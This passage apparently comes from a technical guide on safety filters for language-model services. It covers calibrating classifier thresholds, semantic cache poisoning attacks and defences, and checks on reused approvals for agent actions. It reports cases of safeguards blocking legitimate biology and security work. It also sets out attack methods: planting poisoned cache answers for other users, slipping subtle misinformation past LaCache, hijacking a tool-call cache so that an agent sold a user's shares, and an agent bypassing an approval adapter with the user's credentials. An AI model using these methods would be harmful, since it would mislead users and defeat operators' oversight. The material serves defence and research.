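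With 2,000 calibration items and a target of 1%, the system blocks an item if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high or higher, because 20/2,001 is just under 1%. If a new harmless item comes from the same kind of traffic, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 2,001 scores, so its chance of landing in the top 20 is 20/2,001. Ties count against blocking and can only lower that chance. For harmless items, therefore,

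$$P\big(p(X) \le \alpha \mid \text{harmless}\big) \le \alpha$$

The value $p$ is not the probability that an item is harmless. A small $p$ only means that few harmless items score so high.

The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% target needs at least 99 examples and a 0.1% target at least 999. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so with these minimums the false positive rate can vary a lot from one set to another. In one of Bista and colleagues' tests with a 1% target, the rate averaged 0.6% with 100 examples and had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between sets. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. They recommend at least 1,000 examples.

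### How ConformalGuard did against other methods

ConformalGuard, published in October 2026, applies this method to classifiers built on language models. Bista and colleagues tested it on public collections of legitimate, phishing and spam emails. To score the emails, they trained BERT, a small encoder, for the task and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability. The table compares ConformalGuard with an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data. The target false positive rate was 1%, and all figures are in per cent.

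| Scorer | False positives, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8 | 99.6 | 0.6 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 93.8 | 0.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 88.7 | 0.1 | 56.4 |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the ordinary threshold. Isotonic regression, which fits a stepwise correction to the scores, did too, except that BERT's rate changed to 1.3%. These three methods missed the 1% target by about 1.2 points on average, and Claude's rate was the furthest off, at 4.0%. Conformal calibration missed by 0.5 points on average, and its rates were always below the target.

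The loss of recall came mostly from coarse scores. Claude's scores took only 11 different values and GPT-4o's only 10, and a threshold can't separate emails with the same score. No threshold on GPT-4o's scores gave a false positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so the conformal method had to use the one that gave 0.1%. Averaging three GPT-4o runs per email produced 105 values and raised recall to 73.2%, at three times the cost. Tighter targets made the problem worse. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, Claude's recall was 4.0%, while BERT's was still 96.8%.

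Some of conformal calibration's advantage over the ordinary threshold may come from how the ordinary threshold handled ties. A threshold that met the 1% target would flag at most 17 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, whereas the 4.0% rate seen in testing would mean flagging about 68. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, so either the validation and test emails differed or the threshold rule mishandled the many emails with equal scores. An ordinary threshold that handled ties correctly might have done nearly as well, as the ordinary threshold did for BERT, whose scores took 1,176 different values. Conformal calibration is still worth using because it takes little computation and handles ties correctly by design.

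### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if new harmless traffic resembles the calibration data. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. The total variation distance between two kinds of traffic is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If this distance between the calibration data and new harmless traffic is $\varepsilon$, the limit on the false positive rate rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \varepsilon$. A distance of 0.02 would raise a 1% limit to 3%.

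The way an operator chooses calibration examples can also make them unrepresentative. If the operator uses only messages that the filter has already cleared, the scores will be unusually low, so the threshold will be too low and the filter will flag more harmless traffic than the target allows. The operator can avoid this by taking a random sample of all traffic and having people check the labels.

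The limit is also an average over all harmless traffic, so it doesn't protect any particular group of users.

The most important limitation for security is that the guarantee does not cover recall. An attacker who rewords a harmful request changes that request's score but not the scores of harmless ones, so recall could fall to zero while the false positive rate stayed on target.

A related method can limit the rate of missed harm instead. Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, applied it to screening orders for synthetic DNA. The method needs at least 999 labelled harmful examples to limit the miss rate to 0.1%. Hasan had about 55 in each calibration set, too few to support a limit below about 1.8%. When the score separated hazardous orders from harmless ones poorly, the method could meet its limit only by flagging every harmless order. This guarantee, too, assumes that future harmful items resemble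 past ones, so it isn't guaranteed to hold against attackers, who look for inputs unlike those a filter already catches. Hasan leaves inputs designed to evade the screen out of scope.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold for every category is easy to explain and test, but it treats an insult the same as help with a weapon. The cost rule above suggests a lower threshold for the most serious categories. But false alarms add up across categories, as they do across classifiers. Keeping the total false-alarm rate for ten categories at 0.1% would mean allowing each one 0.01%. Conformal calibration would then need at least 9,999 harmless examples, though the same examples can be used for every category.

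Developers can also reduce a category's false positives by retraining the classifier instead of moving the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail and retrained it on new examples. Retraining can make a classifier better at separating harmless from harmful requests, whereas raising the threshold always risks lowering recall. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, which is a weaker assurance than a recall figure.

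Rare blocks can fall heavily on language-model developers as well as chemists. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected its restrictions on using Fable 5 for frontier language-model development to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the chatbot example, that would be 3,000 exchanges a day, concentrated among the few people who build such models. Anthropic later made these restrictions visible to users and apologised for getting the balance wrong. Visible blocks also help the operator, because users can report mistaken ones.

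Operators can set different thresholds for groups of users, for example by relaxing the filter for verified security staff, but verification can burden users. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer's angry account, Claude Code found a security flaw in the developer's own product and a safeguard then blocked work on the fix. Applying for an exemption from the safeguard meant waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no certainty of approval. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a route for legitimate users can be too slow for a one-line repair. Each group also needs its own calibration examples, and relaxing the threshold for a group makes its members' accounts more attractive to steal.

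Setting a separate threshold for each action is often the most useful approach, because the operator controls the list of actions and knows how much harm each could do. ConformalGuard clears emails with a $p$ above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and automatically blocks the rest, though staff can reverse the block. At most 10% of legitimate emails then need any attention, and at most 0.5% are blocked. Similarly, at the same score, the shop could answer a question, ask for confirmation before a small refund and have a person review a large one.

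### When the scores drift

An unchanged threshold can become wrong when the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set linear probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model whose activations the probes read. In 18 tests covering 16 model updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test where it fell by more than half, recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

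The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so checking it would not have revealed a problem. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that blocks 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation leaves the ranking unchanged but puts about 9% of harmless prompts over the threshold.

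Most of the large shifts in the false positive rate came from updates that turned a raw model into a chat assistant, which is a bigger change than most products go through. Several smaller updates hardly moved the rate. An operator can't tell in advance how much an update will move it, but can easily check by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many the filter flags. In a wider set of 156 comparisons across model layers, counting caught 93.6% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while an AUC rule caught 1.9%. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases that Shire and Kim examined. The operator should tightly restrict who can edit those prompts, since they now determine the threshold.

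Traffic can also drift when a product gains new customers or a news story prompts unusual questions. Operators can see this in the logs as a change in the share of flagged exchanges, which they should track separately for each category, user group and model version. For the chatbot, chance alone moves the daily total of about 10,090 flags by roughly 100, so a rise of 1,000 is a clear sign that something has changed.

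A loss of recall is almost invisible in the same log. If recall fell from 90% to 45%, the chatbot would raise 45 fewer flags a day, well within the normal variation. The operator can detect the drop only by running a private set of known harmful requests through the filter at regular intervals and after every update. With 100 such requests, the filter would catch about 45 instead of about 90.

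## Caching answers without serving the wrong one

Like a filter, a semantic cache compares a score with a threshold. If it accepts too loose a match, it gives the customer the answer to somebody else's question, and the text may contain no sign of the mistake.

### Exact, prefix and semantic caches

An exact cache returns a stored answer only when the new request matches an old one character for character. It stores each answer under a key, which is a short fingerprint of the request called a hash. The cache is safe as long as the key covers everything the answer depends on, but one extra comma in the request causes a miss.

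A prefix cache stores the model's intermediate work instead of its answers. If every request to the shop's assistant starts with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, the model can process them once and reuse the result. It still reads the rest of each request and writes a fresh answer. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Gemini enable prefix caching by default, as do the common open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang.

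Prefix caches also need an exact match, so they are only as reliable as their hash. Several serving programs used fast hash functions not designed to withstand attack. After searching for about 30 minutes on two processor cores, the researchers could make a vLLM service reuse the wrong stored work every time. They also found that vLLM's image keys left out information needed to tell some images apart. Their remedies include using cryptographic hash functions, adding some randomness to the key, and recording in it the full input and the customer it belongs to. vLLM and two other projects have adopted fixes.

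A better hash can't repair a semantic cache, which returns a whole answer on an approximate match.

### A semantic lookup, step by step

Suppose the shop's cache holds the question "What time do you open on Sunday?" with the answer "At 10." A customer now asks, "When are you open on Sundays?"

1. The cache computes the new question's embedding.
2. It finds the stored question with the most similar embedding, using the same cosine measure as a relevance filter.
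3. If the similarity is 0.94 and the threshold is 0.90, the cache returns "At 10."
4. If the similarity is below 0.90, the model answers, and the cache stores the new question with its answer.

These steps compare one question with another, and none of them reads the answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, describe the gap with two sets. For a stored question $k$, the cache accepts every request $q$ in

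$$A_k = \{q : \cos(E(k), E(q)) \ge \tau\}$$

where $E$ is the embedding model and $\tau$ the threshold. The stored answer is right only for the requests in a different set, $V_k$, which contains those whose facts, constraints and instructions it fully satisfies. Every request in $A_k$ but outside $V_k$ gets a wrong answer.

### Similar questions that need different answers

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of one customer who asks how to pause a subscription and another who asks how to cancel one. The two questions have very similar embeddings, but a customer who wants to pause and follows the instructions for cancelling loses the subscription.

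Serving the wrong stored answer can also be dangerous. Suppose an adult asks what to take for a fever, and the model suggests aspirin. A parent then asks nearly the same question about a ten-year-old, and the cache returns the same answer. Children under 16 shouldn't take aspirin without a prescription because of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. The answer was safe for the adult, and an output classifier that checks only the answer would likely pass it. An exchange classifier could catch the problem, but only if it runs again on the new question and the stored answer.

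Xin and Abouelseoud found that, on public test sets, a cache with a loose fixed threshold gave a wrong answer to 11–34% of all requests. People who checked a sample without knowing the labels found that very similar pairs were often mislabelled, so the true rates are lower.

A stricter threshold helps only up to a point. If "cancel" scores 0.95 against the stored "pause" question and an honest rewording of "pause" scores 0.91, every threshold that accepts the rewording also accepts the wrong question. A cleverer comparison of the two embeddings can't fully solve this either, because an embedding compresses the text and may drop the detail that mattered. *Similarity Is Not Validity* puts this as an inequality from information theory:

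$$I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; X)$$

Here $Y$ is whether the hit is valid, $X$ is the full text of both questions and the stored answer, $Z$ is the pair of embeddings, and $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another. A defence has to use the text itself to recover the lost detail.

### Why a key that tolerates paraphrase can't resist collisions

Cryptographic hashes have an avalanche effect. If one bit of the input changes, each bit of the output should change with a probability of 50%, so about 128 bits of a 256-bit hash flip. An attacker learns nothing from getting close to the right input, and finding a second text with the same hash is impractical.

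A semantic key, by contrast, should barely change when the wording changes slightly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that this property makes semantic caches inherently vulnerable to key collisions, in which the cache treats two requests with different meanings as the same. An attacker can gradually adjust a request until its key is close enough to a chosen key to match. A looser similarity threshold produces more cache hits but also makes such a match easier to achieve.

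They support the argument with a lower bound on wrong hits. Let $h$ be the probability that the cache returns a given stored answer, and let $B$ be the set of requests for which that answer is wrong. Then

$$\Pr[p \in B \mid \text{hit}] \ge 1 - \frac{\Pr[p \notin B]}{h}$$

If a cache returns a stored answer for more requests than it correctly answers, some of those hits must be wrong. For example, if the answer is correct for 1% of requests and the cache returns it for 2%, at least half of the hits are wrong.

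The bound is weaker than the argument around it. When $h$ is no larger than the share of requests that the answer suits, the bound is zero or negative and rules nothing out. A key that captured meaning perfectly could accept every paraphrase and still keep different questions apart. These goals conflict because embeddings only approximate meaning and change smoothly with the text. The conflict affects only the key, so a cache can still protect its users by checking something besides the key.

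### What another user receives

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the weakness in January 2026. Their attacker could send requests and read the replies like any other customer, but couldn't see the embedding model or edit the cache. In about 86% of attempts, a later harmless question from another user retrieved the entry the attacker had planted. The answer did what the attacker intended slightly less often, in 81% to 83% of cases, because the model sometimes refused to write what the attacker wanted. The hit rate was 81% on a semantic cache built with Amazon's cloud services and 88% on one built with Microsoft's.

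The test used only 50 harmless questions. An attacker also has to guess what somebody will ask before the entry expires, but this isn't hard for a shop, where many customers ask the same few things. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed a similar attack on all three major public clouds and found that existing defences against adversarial prompts didn't stop it.

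The victim reads an answer that the attacker chose, under the shop's name. If an attacker plants a false document in a database, the model processes it alongside other text and may not use it. A cached answer, by contrast, goes straight to the user and to everyone else who asks something similar until the entry expires.

An agent's cache may store actions. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues attacked a cache of tool calls, the agent's accuracy fell from 87% to about 3%. In a staged trading example, a user asked about market news and the agent placed an order to sell the user's shares.

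### What response times reveal

A cached request gets a faster reply, so anyone who shares the cache can learn something about other customers' requests from response times. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, ran statistical audits of commercial services and found prompt caches shared across all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The timings also revealed an unpublished detail of the design of OpenAI's embedding model.

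The remedy is to keep each customer's cache separate. Fahey (2026) writes in *CacheProbe* that most providers now do this by account or organisation. The paper investigates whether OpenRouter, a gateway that passes on requests under shared credentials, undoes that separation. A provider that separates caches by account may treat everyone using such a gateway as one customer. A company that resells model access should therefore check how the cache identifies customers.

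Separate caches also stop one customer from planting an answer for another. They don't help if the attacker's text reaches the victim's own requests, for instance through a document the assistant retrieves. Separate caches also lower the hit rate, because customers can no longer reuse each other's cached answers.

Operators have tried simpler protections for shared caches. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, adding a secret text to every request before computing its embedding lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, and most attacks still worked. Filters that look for unnatural text do badly against fluent attacks. *Similarity Is Not Validity* reports that one such filter blocked under 5% of fluent poisoned entries.

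### LaCache compares the start of a fresh answer

An attacker controls the wording of the planted request but has less control over the model's answer, which does harm only if it differs from the answer to an honest request. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this limited control over the answer as a defence. Each cache entry holds the request's key, the answer, and a second key computed from the answer's first $k$ tokens, with $k$ set to 20.

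1. The cache looks up the new request as usual. On a miss, the model answers.
2. On a hit, a small, fast model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new request.
3. The cache compares these tokens with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer.
4. If they match, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise the main model writes a full answer, reusing as much of the fresh start as it can, and the cache stores the result.

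In the aspirin example, a fresh answer about a ten-year-old would probably start with a warning, so it wouldn't match the stored advice for an adult.

Liang and colleagues prove that LaCache detects a collision with a probability of at least $1 - p_2$, under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker's answer $y^*$ differs clearly from the honest answer $y$:

$$d(y, y^*) > \frac{\delta_2}{C}$$

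Here $d$ is the distance between the embeddings and $C$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Two texts more than $\delta_2$ apart get the same key with a probability below $p_2$. The second assumption is that the difference already shows in the first $k$ tokens:

$$d(y_k, y_k^*) > \epsilon^{\,k_{\min} - k}\, d(y, y^*)$$

where $k_{\min}$ is the length of the shorter answer and $\epsilon$ is another constant between 0 and 1. If $k$ is large enough that $\epsilon^{\,k_{\min}-k} \ge C$, the two inequalities together put the openings more than $\delta_2$ apart. They then share a key with a probability below $p_2$, so the check catches the collision with a probability of at least $1 - p_2$.

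With $p_2 = 0.01$, the bound is 99%. Repeating the check with $m$ independent hash functions would raise it to $1 - p_2^m$, but the researchers concede that embedding models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. They measured a $p_2$ of zero on 500 random pairs of questions, but the true rate could still be about 0.6% with a sample of that size, and attackers don't pick pairs at random. The first assumption held for more than 95% of the attack answers they tested, and the proof does not cover the rest.

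In the main tests, the cache returned planted answers for 79% to 95% of the targeted questions without LaCache and at most 4% with it, though one other kind of attack still reached 14%. When attackers designed their attacks around LaCache, at most 4 of 200 planted entries got past it. The cache answered 95% to 100% of legitimate paraphrases without LaCache and 85% to 93% with it. The researchers estimate that a cache with LaCache saves 73% to 97% as much computing time as an ordinary cache.

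The check covers only the first twenty tokens. When the stored answer started correctly and turned harmful later, the attack succeeded in 17% of attempts. In most of those cases the correct answer came first, and the harmful part often contradicted it, so an attentive reader might notice.

A wrong answer can also resemble the right one from the start. "The tallest mountain in the Alps is the Matterhorn" differs from the correct sentence only in the name of the mountain. In the tests for *Similarity Is Not Validity*, LaCache blocked every entry in the crudest class of attack but only 37% to 39% of the fluent poisoned entries. That paper promotes a rival defence, so its tests may favour its own method, but the weakness follows from LaCache's first assumption. Liang and colleagues exclude subtle misinformation from their scope and consider it of limited value to an attacker. That seems optimistic,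 because an attacker can alter a dose or phone number by changing only a few characters.

### Finding what a poisoned request added

The rival defence relies on a different constraint. A poisoned request has to resemble the victim's question, but it must also contain something extra, because the question alone would have produced the right answer. The cache therefore stores shortened versions of each request and checks whether any of them fits the new question better than the full text does:

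$$\text{DG}(k, q) = \max_{s} \cos(E(s), E(q)) - \cos(E(k), E(q))$$

Here $s$ ranges over the shortened versions of the stored request $k$. If the full text has a similarity of 0.91 to the new question and the most similar shortened version has 0.96, the gain is 0.05. This is suspicious because cutting words from a genuine paraphrase usually lowers the similarity.

Polite additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a gain. A second check therefore looks for traces of the deleted words in the stored answer, and the cache rejects the hit only if both checks flag it. With thresholds set to reject about 5% of valid hits, the two checks blocked 82% to 98% of poisoned entries, depending on the attack. They added about 0.02 milliseconds per hit, whereas an LLM judge took 4.4 seconds and blocked about 70% of the fluent entries. The best adaptive attack succeeded 8.7% of the time.

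The defence did worse on a different set of questions, where it blocked 65% of poisoned entries. It also assumes that the stored request contains all of the attacker's text. If part of that text came from a retrieved document, there may be nothing in the request to delete.

### SafeCache checks whether the conditions still hold

Most wrong cache hits involve no attacker. For example, a customer might ask about a refund before logging in and again afterwards, or ask about an order that has arrived since the last question. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCache, which records the conditions that a stored answer relied on and compares them with the new situation, including who or what the answer concerns, what the user is allowed to do, and the state of any tools.

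Fixed rules extract $M$ conditions from the stored exchange and a second list from the new request and its context. For each stored condition $e_i$, SafeCache finds the most similar new condition $c_j$, and averages the shortfalls into a mismatch score:

$$D = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Big(1 - \max_j \text{sim}(e_i, c_j)\Big)$$

Suppose the shop's stored refund answer relied on four conditions: the customer was logged in, the order was theirs, the parcel had arrived, and the return period was still open. If the first three match perfectly and the last has a similarity of only 0.2, the mismatch is

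$$\frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 0.8}{4} = 0.2$$

This looks low, although the one failed condition settles the matter.

SafeCache therefore has a contradiction guard, another set of rules that checks for direct conflicts, such as "authorised" against "not authorised". A single conflict prevents the cache from returning the answer directly, whatever the average. SafeCache also measures how far each condition's best match scores above the second best, since a near tie makes the score unreliable.

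SafeCache then returns the cached answer directly if the questions are similar, the risk and uncertainty are low, and there is no conflict. In borderline cases, a language model checks whether the cached answer is still valid, but these checks are limited to a fixed share of requests. In all other cases, the main model writes a new answer. It also does this if the checking model fails or gives an unclear verdict, so the system fails closed and the customer only waits a little longer.

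Pan and colleagues tested SafeCache on 3,225 pairs of requests, about half of which needed a new answer. The table compares two SafeCache settings against fixed similarity thresholds. Results are in per cent, and costs are estimates relative to having no cache.

| Method | Requests given a valid cached answer | Invalid share of cached answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.90 | 39.7 | 10.4 | 56 |
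| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 38.5 | 0.8 | 61 |
| SafeCache, up to 16% of cases checked | 36.4 | 0.2 | 65 |
| SafeCache, up to 30% of cases checked | 40.2 | 0.4 | 61 |

At the same cost as the 0.99 threshold, SafeCache returned slightly more valid answers and half as many invalid ones. The contradiction guard contributed most. Without it, the invalid share rose from 0.4% to 0.9% and valid cached answers fell from 40.2% to 31.9%. Valid answers probably fell because the limits have to be tuned more strictly without the guard. SafeCache also returned none of the planted answers in a test based on Zhang, Liu and colleagues' attack.

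Both SafeCache settings in the table had a target of zero invalid answers on the tuning data, but both let some through on new data. The test pairs also involve the kinds of change that the rules cover, such as changes in authorisation and tool state. A condition that the rules can't express may go unnoticed, so an operator would have to write and test rules for its own product.

### A budget for wrong answers

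Some operators can tolerate a few wrong answers if they know how many to expect. vCache, an open-source cache, lets the operator set a limit $\delta$ on the error rate. Whenever it calls the model, it compares the new answer with the nearest stored one and records whether they agree. It uses these records to estimate how the chance of a wrong answer depends on similarity for each entry.

Let $r$ be a cautious, deliberately high estimate of that chance. If $r$ is at most $\delta$, vCache returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns it only with probability $\delta / r$ and calls the model the rest of the time. The chance of serving a wrong answer is then at most

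$$r \times \frac{\delta}{r} = \delta$$

With a limit of 1% and an estimated risk of 5%, vCache would return the stored answer one time in five.

This caution prevents many hits. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) found that vCache used only 12% to 55% of its allowed errors on three public datasets. In 33% to 64% of its decisions, the nearest entry had too few records for vCache to return a cached answer. The paper's cache, Surplus, pools records across paraphrases and applies one error limit to the whole stream of requests. It produced 40% more hits than vCache on those datasets. *MVR-cache* (2026) also reports more hits within the same error limit, by comparing requests segment by segment instead of whole.

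Surplus checks itself by sending a random share $\phi$ of its intended hits to the model anyway. If $A$ of the stored answers in this sample turn out to be wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers served is

$$\frac{1-\phi}{\phi} \times A$$

If 3 errors turn up in a 5% sample of cache hits, the estimate is 57 more among the unsampled hits. This estimate needs no assumption about how traffic changes over time, whereas a threshold set once can fail badly when traffic changes. In one test where the topics arrived in order, a threshold fitted to the first 10% of requests produced more than 11 times the allowed errors.

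A guaranteed error limit can still mislead an operator. vCache measures disagreement with a fresh answer from the same model, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports a test of a vCache-style cache in which 62% to 92% of hits were factually wrong, because the model was usually wrong on those questions. The guarantee also assumes that requests are independent draws from the same traffic, which an attacker's requests are not. Even without an attacker, a 1% limit allows 10,000 wrong answers in a million requests.

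An operator can also have a small model check doubtful hits before serving them. Xin and Abouelseoud calculated that a perfect checker would add 20 to 28 percentage points to the hit rate without adding errors. An off-the-shelf checker added at most about 3 points on chat prompts and made results worse on search queries. Training it on each dataset's own borderline cases made it better than a fixed threshold at every setting they compared. But on several years of real customer-support messages, the traffic changed so much that this training made results worse. An operator that trains such a checker should keep testing it on recent requests.

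### Checking stored answers against their sources

An answer that was right last month may be wrong after the shop edits its returns policy. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes GroundedCache, for systems that retrieve documents before answering. It retrieves the documents again for every new question and returns the stored answer only if four checks pass:

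- The new question is similar to the stored one.
- The two questions retrieved mostly the same passages.
- Those passages haven't changed version.
- Enough of the answer's words appear in the newly retrieved passages.

On one dataset, a plain semantic cache gave wrong answers to up to 35% of requests, while GroundedCache gave none. On a dataset of conversations, after the documents were edited, the rate was 51.5% with the plain cache and 1.5% with GroundedCache.

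GroundedCache achieved this largely by returning few cached answers. On the first dataset, it answered about 4% of repeated questions from the cache, compared with 41% for the plain cache, and was only 4% faster than having no cache. Shah traces much of the loss to a version check that reacts to harmless differences in wording, and expects a simple fix to restore many cache hits. In conversations, GroundedCache returned few cached answers and most of them were wrong, because the meaning of a question like "how much is it?" depends on what came before. Shah concludes that operators should mostly switch off answer caching for such conversations.

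The word check provided nearly all the protection in these tests, but it can miss small changes. By default it requires 60% of an answer's significant words to appear in the passages, and it ignores words with fewer than three characters. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, an old answer that says "30 days" could still pass. The shop would have to rely on the version check, or delete every answer based on a page whenever someone edits that page.

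### What to keep out of the cache

Even with these defences, operators still have to decide which answers to store and who may receive them. Answers are poorly suited to any semantic cache if they depend on the customer's identity, permissions, health or account, or on anything that changes by the hour. The shop should look up an order's status every time. It should never reuse a tool call or a refund decision, because a wrong hit there moves money. Stored approvals raise the same problem for the guardrail system itself, and the next section covers them.

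Sharing needs a stricter rule than storing. The table gives one possible policy for the shop.

| Content | Store it? | Share it between customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, delivery prices, returns policy | Yes, until the source page changes | Yes, if staff wrote or approved the answer |
| Model answers to customers' general questions | Briefly | No |
| Order status, account details, personal advice | No | No |
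| Tool calls and refund decisions | No | No |
| The operator's instructions, in a prefix cache | Yes | Yes |
| Customers' messages and documents, in a prefix cache | Briefly | No |

The first row probably offers most of the savings. Thousands of customers ask a shop about its opening hours, but few customers ask the same question twice, so a separate semantic cache for each customer would seldom produce a hit. If only staff can add entries to the shared cache, an attacker can't plant an answer through the chat. A key collision can then only return an approved answer that was written for a different question. That can still mislead someone, so the shared answers should make sense on their own. For example, "To pause your subscription, ..." is safer than "Click the second button."

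A cache can also keep returning an answer that the current output classifier would block, because the answer passed an older version. The shop should clear the cache whenever it tightens a filter, or run the new filter on every stored answer. It should also record which account and request created each entry, so that staff can find and remove bad ones after an incident.

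## Making every request pass the check

Stored approvals can go wrong in much the same way as stored answers, but the mistake lets through an action instead of text. A request can also skip a check because somebody exempted its sender, or because the check is down or too slow. An attacker can also make a check block honest customers, which tempts the operator to switch it off.

### When an old approval no longer fits

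Suppose the shop's staff approve a tool that looks up delivery dates. The system stores "allowed" under the tool's name, so the assistant can use the tool without asking again. A month later, the supplier adds a function that changes delivery addresses. The stored approval still matches the name, though nobody has reviewed the new function. In 2025, a coding tool had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-54136) and kept trusting an approved component after it had changed. Approvals also go stale when the policy changes, such as when the shop lowers its refund limit. The same happens when a user's rights change, such as when an employee moves from refunds to marketing.

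A log doesn't solve this problem. An entry such as "Alice approved" leaves out what she saw, which version she approved and which policy applied. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose storing these details with each approval and checking them immediately before any action that nobody can undo. The system may reuse an earlier approval only if it passes a three-part test:

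1. The policy version is the same as before.
2. The new case matches the old one exactly, once the system has removed differences that don't matter, such as the order of the files.
3. The earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the requirement, and the system has fresh evidence of this.

If any part fails, a person has to review the case. The match is exact, so two cases that are merely close in meaning can't pass as the same, as they can in a semantic cache.

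In one of the researchers' examples, a coding agent proposes changes to a program. The key for each change combines the repository (the program's code store), the policy version, the results of automated tests and scans, and the change itself. Suppose Priya approves a change to the shop's returns page on Monday, a colleague undoes it by mistake on Tuesday, and the agent proposes it again on Wednesday.

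| What is different on Wednesday | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The system reuses Priya's approval |
| Only the invisible characters that end each line | The system reuses Priya's approval |
| A new policy requires a security specialist's review | The first part fails |
| The change has one more line of code | The second part fails |
| A security scan of the same code now gives a warning | The second part fails |
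| Priya has lost the right to approve changes | The third part fails |

The test detects only changes that alter the key. If an edit to another file on Tuesday altered what Priya's change does, the key would still match unless the tests or scans gave a different result. For the delivery tool, the key should include a hash of the tool's code and description, so that any update requires a new approval. An operator who stores a classifier's "safe" verdicts should include the classifier's version in the key.

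### Enforcing the approval

The reuse test is useless if the agent can act without it. In the researchers' design, only a small separate program, the adapter, holds the credential for the action. It runs the action if four conditions hold. First, the steps the system actually took must include the required approval. Second, the decision must rest on the policy version and approval records that the system fixed at the start. Third, the item must be identical to the approved one, which the adapter checks by hash. Fourth, any reused approval must have passed the three-part test, and any automatic approval the checks that its rule requires.

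Each time the system reuses an approval, it creates a new record that points to the original decision by a person or an authorised rule. It can't base one reused approval on another, so an auditor can always find the original decision.

With this arrangement, an attacker who takes over the agent can prevent actions but can't forge an approval. However, coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. An agent with that access could bypass the adapter, so the operator first has to move the credentials out of its reach.

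Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded decisions from three public datasets to see how often exact reuse would have saved a review. They also tried adding automatic rules, such as one that approves documentation changes that pass certain checks. The table gives, in per cent, the share of reviews avoided and how often the result differed from the human reviewer's decision.

| Type of decision | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement among those | Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement among those |
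|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code | 0.9 | 4 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Publishing translations | 16.8 | 32 | 25.0 | 42 |
| Accepting writing suggestions | 72.0 | 38 | 72.0 | 38 |

Reuse saved almost no work on code, where the key was detailed, and was unreliable for translations and writing. The translation key contains the source text but not the machine's draft, and the writing key contains the preceding text but not the suggestion. Different drafts or suggestions can therefore share a key, which probably explains some of the disagreement. A disagreement isn't always an error, since two competent editors may polish the same sentence differently.

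The translation rule did even worse than reuse. It skipped review for short, low-risk passages that passed checks on vocabulary and structure, but human reviewers had decided differently in about 63% of the cases it added. Some reviewers had smoothed clumsy phrasing or changed the word order, which the rule's checks didn't cover. An operator who writes automatic approval rules should therefore list what the checks cannot detect, and have a person review any case where those gaps matter.

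The public datasets contained no reviewer credentials, so the researchers could test the third part only on invented credentials. They also haven't compared the design with an approval system in live use. The design guarantees only that the action matches what somebody approved, and a valid approval can still be a bad decision.

### An exemption that lasted eleven months

Operators sometimes let traffic skip a check on purpose. For example, engineers might exempt internal tests so that a filter doesn't interrupt them. But an exemption can end up covering traffic that nobody meant to include.

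Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that about 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

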